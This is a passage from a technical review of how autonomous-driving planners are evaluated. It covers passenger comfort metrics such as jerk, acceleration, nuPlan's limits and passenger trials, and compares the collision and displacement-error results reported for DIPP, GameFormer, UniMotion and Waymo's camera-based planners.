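Smoothing is the usual remedy. nuPlan (2023), a planning benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, simulates driving at ten steps a second. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), nuPlan's comfort check uses a Savitzky–Golay filter to smooth acceleration over 8 samples (0.8 s) and compute jerk over 15 samples (1.5 s). The filter fits a parabola to each window of samples, and the parabola's slope at the middle of the window gives the jerk.

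The 15-sample fit alone cuts the jerk error from 45 m/s³ to about 0.5 m/s³ when applied to accelerations from the noisy positions above. It also flattens real jerk peaks. If the car taps its brakes, with deceleration building up to 2 m/s² in 0.2 s and releasing just as fast, the true jerk is 10 m/s³ in each direction, but the fitted jerk is at most 0.9 m/s³.

A jerk figure therefore means little without its window. The window also has to be fixed in seconds, since 15 samples cover 1.5 s at ten samples a second but only 0.75 s at twenty. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues double the sample counts to apply nuPlan's check in a simulator that runs at 20 steps a second. They also smooth the whole drive before cutting it into segments, because filtering each segment alone distorts the values at its ends.

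In log replay, jerk also depends on replanning. The drive can be rough even when every plan is smooth, because the car carries out only the first step of each plan. If successive plans alternate between speeding up at 0.5 m/s² and slowing down at 0.5 m/s², the jerk has a magnitude of 10 m/s³ at every 0.1 s step.

### Three ways to summarise a drive

A 15-second drive has about 150 values of jerk, which researchers have to reduce to one number. Huang and colleagues average the absolute values over the scene, and do the same for longitudinal and lateral acceleration. A drive passes nuPlan's check if six quantities all stay within their limits on every frame, and fails otherwise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compute the share of steps on which a quantity falls outside a comfort envelope, which is a set of upper and lower limits.

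Two drives can have the same average jerk magnitude but very different peaks. In one hypothetical 15-second drive, the car brakes hard once. Its deceleration climbs to 5 m/s² in half a second and falls back to zero in the next half second, so the magnitude of its jerk is 10 m/s³ for one second and zero for the other fourteen. In another drive of the same length, the car's acceleration varies gently throughout, with a jerk of 0.67 m/s³ that changes sign every second.

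| Summary | One hard brake | Gentle wavering |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute jerk | 0.67 m/s³ | 0.67 m/s³ |
| nuPlan's check | fail | pass |
| Steps with jerk above 0.6 m/s³ | 6.7% | 100% |
| Steps with jerk above 1.5 m/s³ | 6.7% | 0% |

Average absolute jerk measures how much the acceleration varies over a drive, but not how abruptly. Adding up the absolute jerk gives the total rise and fall in acceleration, however fast it changes. Braking to 5 m/s² and releasing contributes 10 m/s², which averages 0.67 m/s³ over 15 seconds whether the driver stamps on the pedal or spends five seconds easing it down and five more easing it up. Five separate taps to 1 m/s² give the same average. DIPP's optimiser instead minimises the squared jerk at each step, along with the squares of the acceleration, steering angle and steering rate. Squaring penalises abrupt changes, which DIPP's published score does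 not measure.

An all-or-nothing check detects a single bad moment, but longer drives are more likely to fail it. If a planner has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation on each frame, it fails 14% of 15-second drives and 45% of one-minute drives. The check also gives the same result for a slight excess as for a huge one.

The hard brake in the table fails nuPlan's check because of its deceleration. The 1.5 s fit lowers its computed jerk to about 3.6 m/s³, below the 4.13 m/s³ limit. If the braking had peaked at 4 m/s², with the same 10 m/s³ of jerk as it built up and eased off, the drive would have passed.

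The share of steps depends heavily on the chosen limit, as the last two rows show, and also on which steps count. Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave out the steps after a car has reached its goal or the simulator has removed it, since otherwise a car could improve its comfort score by finishing early. They also report the worst overshoot as a percentage of the limit, which distinguishes a jerk of 3 m/s³ from one of 30 m/s³.

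### Limits taken from drivers

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the Occupant's Preference Metric of Bae and colleagues as their envelope. It limits forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk, and the limits vary with the occupant's preferred riding style. Bae and colleagues took the limits from earlier work on public transport and human drivers, and ran no passenger trials to set them.

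The strictest values come from people standing on a subway, who could keep their balance without holding on at a steady acceleration of about 0.93 m/s². The largest jerk in that work averaged about 0.6 m/s³. For seated car passengers, Bae and colleagues consider an acceleration of around 2 m/s² and a jerk of around 0.9 m/s³ reasonable. They support the braking value with a study of human driving in which 99% of braking fell between 0.5 and 2 m/s², though the hardest braking reached 5.08 m/s² and the hardest acceleration 3.07 m/s². Other driving research they cite found lateral accelerations of up to about 4 m/s² and jerk that rarely exceeded 2 m/s³ outside emergencies.

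In their simulations, the same route took about 274 seconds on a cautious setting and 145 on an aggressive one. Much of the difference comes from bends, where a lateral acceleration limit of $a^{\text{lat}}$ caps speed at $\sqrt{a^{\text{lat}}R}$ for a bend of radius $R$. In simulation, 88% of samples stayed within the acceleration limits on the cautious setting and 81% on the aggressive one. On the road, the Kia reached 1.93 m/s² in one turn, above the lateral limit of 1.5 m/s², because its speed lagged behind the planned reduction.

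A car that never exceeded such limits would be slow to stop. Under the aggressive setting, which allows 2.5 m/s² of braking and 1.5 m/s³ of jerk, a car at 10 m/s needs about 28 m to stop, while one that immediately brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m. A planner's comfort limits therefore need an exception for emergencies, or some collisions become unavoidable.

nuPlan's limits are looser, and their origin is different again. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe them as fitted to expert driving, so they mark the edge of what skilled drivers did. Nobody asked passengers what they thought of those drives. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, the documentation of a scoring tool for open-source driving software, lists limits of this family: acceleration between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s², lateral acceleration up to 4.89 m/s², total jerk up to 8.37 m/s³ and longitudinal jerk up to 4.13 m/s³. The other two quantities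 in nuPlan's check are the turning rate and its rate of change, which nuPlan's public code caps at 0.95 rad/s and 1.93 rad/s². A car turning at 0.95 rad/s comes close to the lateral limit at only 5 m/s.

### What passengers reported

de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, asked people directly. They seated 23 university staff and students, with a mean age of 28.8, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed and their hands on their laps while the platform delivered 136 short pushes forward, backward, left and right. Peak accelerations ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks went up to 15 m/s³. Some pushes followed a smooth wave, and others rose and fell in straight lines.

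After each push, the participant gave a number for discomfort relative to an average push worth 100. At the end, each participant matched their own numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", so that de Winkel and colleagues could compare one person's ratings with another's. For forward pushes with a wave shape, a typical participant's ratings changed at these accelerations:

| Label | Peak acceleration |
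|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | up to 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | above 2.12 m/s² |

The thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pushes and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones, possibly because a seat supports the body well only when the push comes from behind. By these thresholds, the 10 m/s turn on a 50 m radius, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², is "terrible", yet plenty of drivers would take that bend at that speed. De Winkel and colleagues recorded urban driving in The Hague, where one acceleration event in a hundred exceeded 2.2 m/s².

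The participants' closed eyes probably explain part of the gap. Several said that the unpredictability of the pushes made them uncomfortable, and a passenger who can see a bend coming can brace for it. De Winkel and colleagues kept participants' eyes closed so that the results would also apply to people in other seats or facing backward. Their thresholds are therefore a better guide for a passenger looking at a phone than for one watching the road.

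Across all participants, an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration made a forward push about 2.3 labels worse. An extra 10 m/s³ of peak jerk made it about half a label better, the opposite of the expected effect. But individual results varied, with higher jerk reducing discomfort for 12 people, increasing it for 6 and having no clear effect on the other 5.

The design makes this hard to interpret because, at the same peak acceleration, a push with more jerk has to be shorter. A wave that peaks at 0.75 m/s² lasts 1.2 s if its peak jerk is 4 m/s³ and 0.3 s if it is 15 m/s³. Some participants said the sharpest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the kick. de Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that jerk makes discomfort worse, and they did not test the abrupt onset of hard braking.

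*Control Method of Autonomous Vehicle Considering Compatibility of Riding Comfort* found the opposite in an experiment with real lane changes. Comfort depended mainly on jerk, more than on acceleration, and the shape of the path also mattered. The two results may differ because a lane change has to move the car a fixed distance sideways, so it cannot be as short as the pushes, which lasted a fraction of a second.

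Older transport studies do not settle what limits people tolerate, partly because measured jerk depends on how the signal is filtered. A 1976 survey of public transport, reviewed by de Winkel and colleagues, concluded that steady accelerations up to 1.08–1.47 m/s² were acceptable and that jerk above 2.94 m/s³ probably was not. In a study of Swedish trains, half of the passengers reported discomfort at a lateral jerk of 0.6 m/s³. That study filtered its signals in two ways, and one of its jerk thresholds was 0.42 m/s³ with one filter and 1.18 m/s³ with the other. Among train passengers, those walking tolerated the least, followed by those standing and then those sitting.

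Formal standards vary as much. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of traffic-safety measures, lists values of 0.1 g/s for safety in curves and 0.5 g/s from a United Nations vehicle regulation (about 1 and 5 m/s³). The international standard for adaptive cruise control allows forward accelerations of 2 to 4 m/s², depending on speed, but de Winkel and colleagues point out that it gives no empirical basis for these values.

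The bend of 50 m radius makes the differences between the sources easy to compare:

| Source of the limit | Lateral limit | Top speed on the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, cautious setting | 0.9 m/s² | 6.7 m/s |
| de Winkel and colleagues, sideways "so-so" | 0.98 m/s² | 7.0 m/s |
| Bae and colleagues, aggressive setting | 3.5 m/s² | 13.2 m/s |
| nuPlan | 4.89 m/s² | 15.6 m/s |

nuPlan's limit is a test for unusual driving, and a drive that passes it may be one that most passengers would hate. The limits from standing riders and closed-eye pushes are too strict to apply to every step of a city drive, since a planner that kept to them would hold up the traffic behind it at every bend.

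### Vibration, shocks and sickness

ISO 2631, on human exposure to whole-body vibration, is the standard that planning papers cite most often for comfort. Its vibration method weights accelerations by frequency, because people are more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and takes the root mean square. When de Winkel and colleagues tested the method on their 23 participants, it explained a median of 24% of the variation in a person's ratings, compared with 75% for their own regression on acceleration, jerk, direction and shape. The method predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, where participants reported less.

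A separate part of the standard deals with shocks. It estimates how the spine responds to a push and combines the peaks $A_i$ of that response into one dose:

$$D=\Big(\sum_i A_i^{6}\Big)^{1/6}$$

This dose explained 61%, mostly because it closely follows peak acceleration. Because of the sixth power, the dose depends mainly on the largest peak. Ten equal brake taps give a dose only 47% higher than one tap, although average absolute jerk would be ten times as high. de Winkel and colleagues tested single pushes, so their data cannot show which measure better matches how people feel about repeated light braking.

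Motion sickness comes from slow movements that last a long time, and researchers measure it with another dose:

$$\text{MSDV}=\sqrt{\int_0^T \tilde a(t)^2\,dt}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the frequency-weighted acceleration and $T$ is the length of the ride. The dose grows with the square root of time, so an hour's ride gives about 15 times the dose of a 15-second clip with the same motion. The measure is meant to capture this growth. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints this formula but computes the plain root mean square of the unweighted acceleration, which doesn't depend on the length of the ride and ignores which frequencies make people ill. The paper's formula for lateral acceleration also uses the change in steering angle instead of the change in heading, so as printed it gives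 zero in a steady turn.

Even the correct dose would be computed from very little motion, because the dataset's recordings last at most 20 seconds. A planner that sways gently from side to side every ten seconds completes at most two sways in that time.

### Discomfort that neither number registers

Average longitudinal jerk and average lateral acceleration leave out lateral jerk, which passengers feel as a sideways lurch when a car enters a bend. The 50 m turn has the same lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² whether the car builds it up over two seconds, at a lateral jerk of 1 m/s³, or in a tenth of a second, at 20 m/s³. Averaged over a scene, these two ways of entering the turn score almost the same. The metrics also leave out vertical motion, because the bicycle model is flat. The dataset's map marks speed bumps, but a planner that drives over one at 15 m/s without braking gets a perfect comfort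 score for that stretch.

A passenger's sense of danger is harder to measure than jerk or acceleration. Staff at Motional say jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, but a comfortable gap to the next vehicle depends on both the distance and the surroundings, such as a concrete wall on the other side. Trained team members log uncomfortable moments on a tablet during the company's test rides, and Motional also collects biometric data. In *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su and Jia (2025) used a simulator that moves in all six directions to study how manoeuvres and driving styles affect discomfort, a subject they consider neglected compared with safety and efficiency.

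A car driving in a straight line at a steady 12 m/s past a cyclist has no jerk and no lateral acceleration, whether it leaves the cyclist 1.5 m of room or 30 cm. The dataset includes the bounding boxes needed to compute that gap, but a single minimum gap would not suit every street.

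## Single plans compared with the recorded drive

Researchers have run several open-loop tests of planners on the dataset since 2022. The displacement errors agree fairly well across papers, but the collision rates do not.

### DIPP against imitation learning

Huang and colleagues cut each 20-second scene into 14 frames that start one second apart, each with two seconds of history and five of future. They trained on 113,622 frames and used another 28,396, from about 2,030 scenes, for both validation and open-loop testing. Neighbouring frames share four of their five future seconds, so the same moment in a drive can be counted as a collision up to five times.

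Two of the four planners in the test only imitate. One outputs only a plan for the ego vehicle. The other also learns to predict the agents, which makes it DIPP without its optimiser. The remaining two use the optimiser, but only DIPP trains it together with the network.

| Planner | Collisions | Off route | Error at 1 / 3 / 5 s | Jerk | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.47% | 4.82% | 0.175 / 1.416 / 4.194 m | 2.88 m/s³ | 3.15 m/s² |
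| Imitation with prediction | 3.93% | 4.54% | 0.127 / 0.892 / 2.901 m | 4.00 m/s³ | 3.94 m/s² |
| Optimiser, separate training | 1.81% | 0.53% | 0.238 / 1.251 / 3.466 m | 0.15 m/s³ | 0.08 m/s² |
| DIPP | 1.80% | 0.51% | 0.227 / 1.187 / 3.335 m | 0.15 m/s³ | 0.08 m/s² |
| Recorded drive | – | – | – | 1.71 m/s³ | 0.10 m/s² |

Imitation with prediction stays closest to the recorded drive at all three times, but it collides more than twice as often as DIPP and leaves the route nine times as often.

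This is partly because the optimiser moves plans away from the recording by design. Its safety penalty applies whenever the centres of the ego vehicle and a conflicting agent are closer than the sum of their lengths plus a gap. For two cars 4.8 m long, that is more than 9.6 m. When a driver stops 2 m behind a queue, the centres are only 6.8 m apart, so the optimiser penalises a perfect copy of that stop and favours one at least 2.8 m further back. This adds to the displacement error but leaves more room for mistakes.

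Joint training, the main idea of the DIPP paper, reduced the 3-second error by about 5% compared with separate training. The number of frames with collisions differed by only about three out of 28,396.

Huang and colleagues also gave the optimiser the agents' actual futures. This reduced the planning error, averaged over the three times, only from 1.583 to 1.388 m. Since nearly nine-tenths of the error remained, most of the error must come from the recorded driver's own choices, such as how briskly to pull away.

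The reverse experiment replaced the learned predictor with one that assumes constant speed and rate of turn. Prediction error rose from 0.740 to 1.871 m, but planning error rose only to 1.811 m. In simulation the same change nearly quadrupled DIPP's failures, so the open-loop planning error barely reflects a fault that greatly affects driving.

### Smoother than the recorded driver

A steady lateral acceleration of 3.94 m/s² would carry a car nearly 2 m sideways in one second. Yet the plans from imitation with prediction are on average only 0.13 m from the recorded position after a second, so their steering must switch quickly from side to side. Training penalises distance from the recorded positions but not the steering itself, so these swings add little to the penalty.

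By contrast, DIPP's plans have less than a tenth of the recorded jerk and less than half of the recorded acceleration (0.27 against 0.62 m/s²). Its optimiser penalises both quantities directly, so these scores partly reflect its cost function and are weak evidence that passengers would prefer the ride.

The recorded jerk is also suspect. It implies that acceleration rises and falls by a total of 1.707 × 5 ≈ 8.5 m/s² every five seconds, as if the average driver sped up at 1 m/s² and then released the pedal about four times in that period. Many frames show a car cruising or waiting at a light, so tracking noise probably accounts for much of this.

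A second measurement supports this. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses its own random tenth of the dataset, prepared by the same method. Its recorded acceleration of 0.67 m/s² and lateral acceleration of 0.10 m/s² are close to the DIPP figures, but its recorded jerk of 3.41 m/s³ is twice as high. Rougher driving should have raised the acceleration too. Jerk takes one more differencing step than acceleration, so a difference in noise or smoothing is the more likely cause.

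For DIPP, the corresponding total change in acceleration is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 m/s². Starting to brake at 2 m/s² and holding it takes a change of 2 m/s², so the average DIPP plan hardly changes its acceleration. This is fine on an open road but could be dangerous behind a car that has just braked, and an average over all frames does not distinguish these cases.

When Huang and colleagues fitted the cost weights to the recorded drives instead of setting them by hand, the weight on acceleration fell from 0.5 to 0.29, the weight on jerk rose from 0.10 to 0.13, and planning error fell from 1.834 to 1.583 m. The recorded drivers seem to have accelerated more freely than the hand-set weights implied, though several other weights changed at the same time.

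Replanning also means passengers feel the jerk of the executed drive, not of any single plan. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the two separately. DIPP's executed jerk in log replay is 1.21 m/s³, eight times its planned jerk. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, points out that an open-loop test also cannot show whether a smooth plan gives up progress for safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

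### GameFormer's comparison and two ablations

At level 0, GameFormer predicts each road user's future without accounting for the others' future movements. At each later level, it revises every prediction using the previous level's predictions for everyone else. Huang and colleagues trained it on 9,000 scenes and tested five-second plans on their 400 interactive scenes. They took the planner's reference route from the recorded future, so the planner had the direction of the ego vehicle's turns but not their timing.

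| Planner | Collisions | Misses (over 4.5 m) | Error at 1 / 3 / 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.25% | 15.61% | 0.216 / 1.273 / 3.175 m |
| DIM | 4.96% | 17.68% | 0.483 / 1.869 / 3.683 m |
| MultiPath++ | 2.86% | 8.61% | 0.146 / 0.948 / 2.719 m |
| MTR | 2.32% | 8.88% | 0.141 / 0.888 / 2.698 m |
| DIPP without refinement | 2.33% | 8.44% | 0.135 / 0.928 / 2.803 m |
| GameFormer | 1.98% | 7.53% | 0.129 / 0.836 / 2.451 m |

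DIM learns a probability distribution over human-like paths and searches it for one that reaches a goal. Huang and colleagues retrained two prediction networks, MultiPath++ and MTR, to plan for the ego vehicle. They ran DIPP without its optimiser, which makes it the same kind of planner as "imitation with prediction" in the DIPP paper. Its errors here are within about 6% of those in that paper.

These six planners rank in the same order by 3-second error as by collisions. The two measures conflicted in the DIPP results, but they agree here, probably because all six planners learn mainly by copying the recording. The other agents' recorded movements fitted around the recorded drive, so a plan that stays near that drive will rarely hit anyone. When an optimiser applies its own safety distance, lower error no longer goes with fewer collisions.

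Ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system, show that the link is loose even for GameFormer. Its training includes an interaction loss that discourages plans from passing close to others. For each step of each possible future, the loss takes the distance $d$ to the nearest predicted position of any other road user and adds

$$\frac{1}{d+1}$$

if $d$ is below a safety margin. The penalty is 0.5 at 1 m and 0.25 at 3 m.

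| Version of GameFormer | Planning ADE | Collisions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.842 m | 2.69% | 8.16% |
| Level 4 (the version chosen) | 0.833 m | 1.98% | 7.53% |
| Level 4, no interaction loss | 0.842 m | 4.17% | 8.46% |
| Level 5 | 0.817 m | 2.45% | 7.77% |
| Level 6 | 0.821 m | 2.38% | 8.26% |

Without the interaction loss, collisions more than double, but the ADE rises by only 9 mm. Both can happen if the loss changes only a few plans. For example, moving 2% of plans by half a metre shifts the average by 1 cm, even though those may be the only plans that were about to hit something.

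A fifth level lowers the ADE by 16 mm but raises the collision rate from 1.98% to 2.45%. Huang and colleagues suggest that people also reason to only a limited depth. The evidence for an optimum at level 4 is weak, because across 400 scenes the two rates are equivalent to collisions in about eight and ten scenes. The interaction-loss result is stronger, at about eight scenes against seventeen. Huang and colleagues also compared the levels on the same scenes used for the headline result, so 1.98% is the lowest of seven collision rates and probably slightly too low.

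### The same planners in other hands

Two later papers retested both DIPP and GameFormer. In *Trajectory Entropy*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retrained GameFormer with its public code and followed its scene selection. Meng and colleagues tested both planners on their own set of 18,095 frames.

| Who ran the test | DIPP: collisions | DIPP: error at 5 s | GameFormer: collisions | GameFormer: error at 5 s |
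|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DIPP paper | 1.80% | 3.34 m | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, GameFormer paper | 2.33% | 2.80 m | 1.98% | 2.45 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.45% | 3.28 m | 4.39% | 2.69 m |
| Meng and colleagues | 3.71% | 3.03 m | 6.87% | 2.36 m |

Each planner's 5-second error differs by less than 20% between papers, but the collision rates differ by a factor of 2.5 for DIPP and 3.5 for GameFormer. GameFormer collides less than DIPP in its own paper, the two are level in the second test, and DIPP collides far less in the third. Retraining GameFormer changed its collision rate by as much as removing the interaction loss did.

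The choice of scenes could explain some of this. DIPP's test frames include cars waiting at red lights, where almost no plan can go wrong. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the same dataset but drops every case with an average speed under 3 m/s, along with some where no lane change was possible, and keeps 2,246 cases for testing. If the car were stationary in half of a test set's scenes, removing those scenes would nearly double the collision rate without any change to the planner.

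The papers also test different versions of DIPP. The GameFormer paper's row for DIPP comes from the network alone, while the DIPP paper's row includes refinement. Different circles or boxes in the collision check may add to the variation. The four tables therefore can't be merged into one ranking.

Zhang and colleagues modify GameFormer so that it stops revising an agent's predicted futures once their spread falls below a hand-set threshold. The collision rate fell from 4.39% for the GameFormer they retrained to 2.65% with the change. The original GameFormer paper reports 1.98%, so the improvement is only meaningful within their test.

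In the same test, DIPP has the lowest miss rate, 7.71% against 12.11% for GameFormer, despite larger average errors at 3 and 5 seconds. For example, ten plans that are each 3.3 m off have a larger average error than nine plans that are 2 m off and one that is 9 m off, which average 2.7 m, but only the second set includes a miss.

Meng and colleagues propose a planner that samples ten possible futures for the traffic and optimises its plan against the worst of them. At ten moments in the plan, it measures how far an agent comes inside the safety distance in each future, and it penalises the worst tenth, which here is one future. Its collision rate is 0.96%, the lowest in the comparison, and its error at 5 seconds is 1.20 m.

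Some other numbers in that comparison are hard to believe. The plain imitation network has an average error of 0.25 m at 5 seconds, about a tenth of what other papers find. A driver who accelerates 0.02 m/s² harder than expected is 0.25 m ahead after five seconds, and no network should be able to predict a driver's intentions that precisely from two seconds of history. The same network collides in 30.6% of frames and has an average jerk of 61 m/s³. Meng and colleagues call its errors artificially low and attribute them to the lack of physical constraints. That explains the jerk, but not how the network predicts the end point so accurately, or why plans within about 0.3 m of a presumably collision-free drive would collide in nearly a third of frames.

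The second imitation baseline uses the sampled plan with the smallest error against the recording, which a car could not identify on the road because the drive would not have happened yet.

The three planners with an optimiser or reasoning levels all have a lateral acceleration of 0.00 m/s². A five-second plan that turns at 2 m/s² for two seconds averages 0.8 m/s², so one such plan in a hundred would raise the overall figure to 0.01. City driving has more turns than that, so the zeros seem more likely to come from a calculation error than from gentle cornering.

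### UniMotion

*UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to simulate traffic, predict it and plan through it. For planning, the network predicts how everyone will move, then assembles the ego vehicle's path from a set of 2,048 half-second movements. Planning uses no optimiser, and its training uses only recorded trajectories.

| Planner | Collisions | Red lights | Off route | Error at 1 / 3 / 5 s |
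|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with prediction | 3.930% | 1.670% | 4.542% | 0.127 / 0.892 / 2.901 m |
| DIPP | 1.802% | 1.235% | 0.506% | 0.227 / 1.187 / 3.335 m |
| UniMotion | 1.565% | 1.309% | 0.477% | 0.083 / 0.591 / 2.246 m |

On these figures, a network trained only to imitate recorded driving has half DIPP's error at 3 seconds and fewer collisions. It runs red lights slightly more often, which Song and colleagues attribute to its lack of traffic-rule constraints.

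All 24 figures in the UniMotion paper's four baseline rows match the DIPP paper to the third decimal, so Song and colleagues evidently copied them and did not rerun the planners. They prepared their planning data "following" DIPP, which drew scenes at random, so if they made a new draw, UniMotion was tested on different frames from the baselines. When others reran DIPP, its collision rate at least doubled, a much bigger change than the 0.24 points between DIPP and UniMotion. On a test set of DIPP's size, that gap is 67 frames, and because neighbouring frames overlap, it could come from as few as 14 separate conflicts. The gap in displacement error is too large to be explained this way.

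The test set may also overlap with UniMotion's training data. Before fine-tuning the network for planning, Song and colleagues trained it on Waymo's official training windows. DIPP drew its random tenth from the whole dataset, 70% of which is official training data. A test set built the same way could include drives already used to train UniMotion unless Song and colleagues held them out, and the main paper does not say that they did. Any overlap would lower the displacement error more than the other metrics.

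In ordinary training, the network plans around the agents' recorded futures, but in use it has only its own predictions. Song and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on those predictions, after replacing the badly wrong ones with the recorded futures. Fine-tuning reduced the 3-second error from 0.794 to 0.591 m and collisions from 1.73% to 1.57%.

The planning results include no comfort scores. Jerk would be worth measuring, because a path built from predefined half-second pieces could have a jolt wherever two pieces meet.

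### Waymo's camera-based planners

In *S4-Driver*, Waymo researchers Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model that takes camera images and writes the ego vehicle's future positions as text. Their benchmark, WOMD-Planning-ADE, pairs the dataset's public trajectories with Waymo's in-house camera images, so researchers outside Waymo cannot repeat the test.

Their best model has an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.655 m over five seconds. DIPP's 3.335 m is about five times larger, but it is the error at the last step, so the two figures can't be compared directly. When the error comes from a constant difference in acceleration, the final error is about three times the average. By that rough rule, an ADE of 0.655 m corresponds to a final error of about 2 m, close to UniMotion's 2.246 m.

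An earlier Waymo model, *EMMA* (2024), has an error of 0.543 m over the same horizon. The caption describes the test as an internal planning benchmark, but another model, MotionLM, has almost identical errors in both papers, which suggests that the tests are the same or nearly the same.

More than 70% of the samples in WOMD-Planning-ADE show a car going straight or stopping, so Xie and colleagues also compute the ADE separately for seven behaviours, including turns and stops, and average the results. Their best model's error rises to 0.830 m on that measure.

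Removing camera images from a simpler version of the model raised its ADE from 0.798 m to 1.081 m, while removing the car's own recent speed and position raised it to 2.009 m. A planner that cannot see the road thus stays, on average, about a metre from the recorded path by continuing the car's recent motion and following a command such as "turn left", but it could not avoid obstacles.

S4-Driver samples several plans and averages them point by point to produce its final plan. This is a sound way to reduce displacement error, because the averaged plan's error can never exceed the samples' average error. But if one sample pulls out into a junction and another waits, the averaged plan moves the car halfway out. Xie and colleagues report no collision or comfort scores that would show how often this happens.

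### What an open-loop collision counts

The agents in an open-loop test don't react to the plan, so the collision count can overstate the danger, as with the recorded car that drives into the late left turn. Planners that keep a long gap to the car ahead are more likely to be hit from behind in this way, and none of the comparisons on the dataset counts these collisions separately from those in which the planned car drives into someone.

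The collision count can also understate the danger. If the recorded ego vehicle pulled out and an oncoming driver braked to let it in, any plan that pulls out at the same moment benefits from that braking, even if the planner did not account for the oncoming car. A plan that passes half a metre in front of a cyclist also does not count as a collision, as long as the shapes do not touch.

A plan adds one frame to the count whether its collision is half a second or 4.5 seconds ahead. A car that replans ten times a second would revise its plan more than forty times before reaching the later collision, but would have almost no room to correct for the earlier one.

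Researchers could easily estimate how often the collision test gives false alarms by running it on the recorded drives, which presumably hit nobody, and counting the contacts it reports. Both papers that include a row for the recorded driver leave its collision entry blank.

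## Planners driving among recorded traffic

In log replay, the ego vehicle starts each plan from where the last one left it. Huang and colleagues tested both DIPP and GameFormer this way. In both studies, an optimiser that refined the network's plan improved safety, progress and comfort together, so the published scores show no trade-off between a smoother ride and distance or success. However, part of this joint improvement comes from how the tests are scored, and neither study deliberately varied comfort to measure its effect on distance or success.

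### Imitation, car-following and DIPP on 100 scenes

Huang and colleagues simulated 100 scenes for the DIPP paper. They count a drive as failed if the ego vehicle touches another agent or leaves its route, and they measure progress as the distance the vehicle covers before the drive fails or the scene ends.

| Planner | Collisions | Off route | Progress | Acceleration | Jerk | Lateral acceleration | Position error at 10 s |
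|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40% | 60% | 8.2 m | 1.86 m/s² | 3.25 m/s³ | 1.87 m/s² | 43.6 m |
| Imitation with prediction | 42% | 58% | 11.1 m | 1.35 m/s² | 1.98 m/s³ | 0.81 m/s² | 42.3 m |
| Offline reinforcement learning (CQL) | 50% | 50% | 16.4 m | 3.46 m/s² | 8.80 m/s³ | 2.15 m/s² | 45.1 m |
| Car-following rule (IDM) | 28% | 0% | 49.4 m | 0.89 m/s² | 2.24 m/s³ | 0.08 m/s² | 30.3 m |
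| Optimiser, separate training | 7% | 0% | 76.3 m | 0.64 m/s² | 1.31 m/s³ | 0.06 m/s² | 10.2 m |
| DIPP | 5% | 0% | 77.6 m | 0.62 m/s² | 1.21 m/s³ | 0.07 m/s² | 9.4 m |
| Recorded drive | – | – | – | 0.62 m/s² | 2.07 m/s³ | 0.11 m/s² | – |

Neither imitation network finishes a single scene. Imitation with prediction had the smallest displacement error in the open-loop test, but in this one it fails after 11 m on average.

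The off-route column shows that the car-following rule and the two planners with an optimiser, which follow a set route, never leave it. The other three have to find their own way and leave the route in at least half of the scenes. The gap between imitation and DIPP therefore reflects the route as well as the optimiser. The GameFormer paper gives a rough idea of how much the route matters. Huang and colleagues ran DIPP's network without its optimiser, which makes it imitation with prediction, but projected its plans onto a reference route. It succeeded in 68% of scenes instead of none. Those scenes were shorter and the network made more predictions, so the route may not explain the whole improvement.

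DIPP's average acceleration matches the recorded driver's, and its jerk is 42% lower. Some of the recorded jerk is probably tracking noise, so the real difference is smaller.

The car-following rule collides in 28 scenes, perhaps partly because it does not slow down for a car about to cross its route.

With perfect foresight, DIPP failed 6 scenes instead of 5. This test is more informative in log replay than it would be on the road, because agents in log replay cannot depart from their recordings, so the planner knew exactly where everyone would be for the next five seconds. Wrong predictions therefore cannot explain the six failures, and the remaining possible causes are the optimiser, its cost function and the test itself. The optimiser searches for a better plan near its starting plan, so a poor start can leave it stuck. When Huang and colleagues replaced the network's starting plan with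 zero acceleration and zero steering, failures rose to 17 and progress fell to 57.5 m.

The same pattern appears on nuPlan. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a replay test with 1,118 scenes and a combined score from 0 to 100. The paper's version of DIPP rose from 73.4 to 74.2 when given the other agents' true futures, and fell to 49.6 when given no predictions. A planner evidently needs a rough idea of where others are going, but these planners gain little from an exact one.

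The DIPP paper's ablations list DIPP's progress as 76.3 m and its average position error as 4.1 m, whereas its main results show 77.6 m and errors that average 5.0 m. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is safest to compare the ablation figures only with one another.

### What the optimiser minimises

DIPP's optimiser chooses 50 accelerations and 50 steering angles, one pair for each tenth of a second. Together they form the plan $u$, and the optimiser looks for the plan with the smallest sum of squared, weighted costs:

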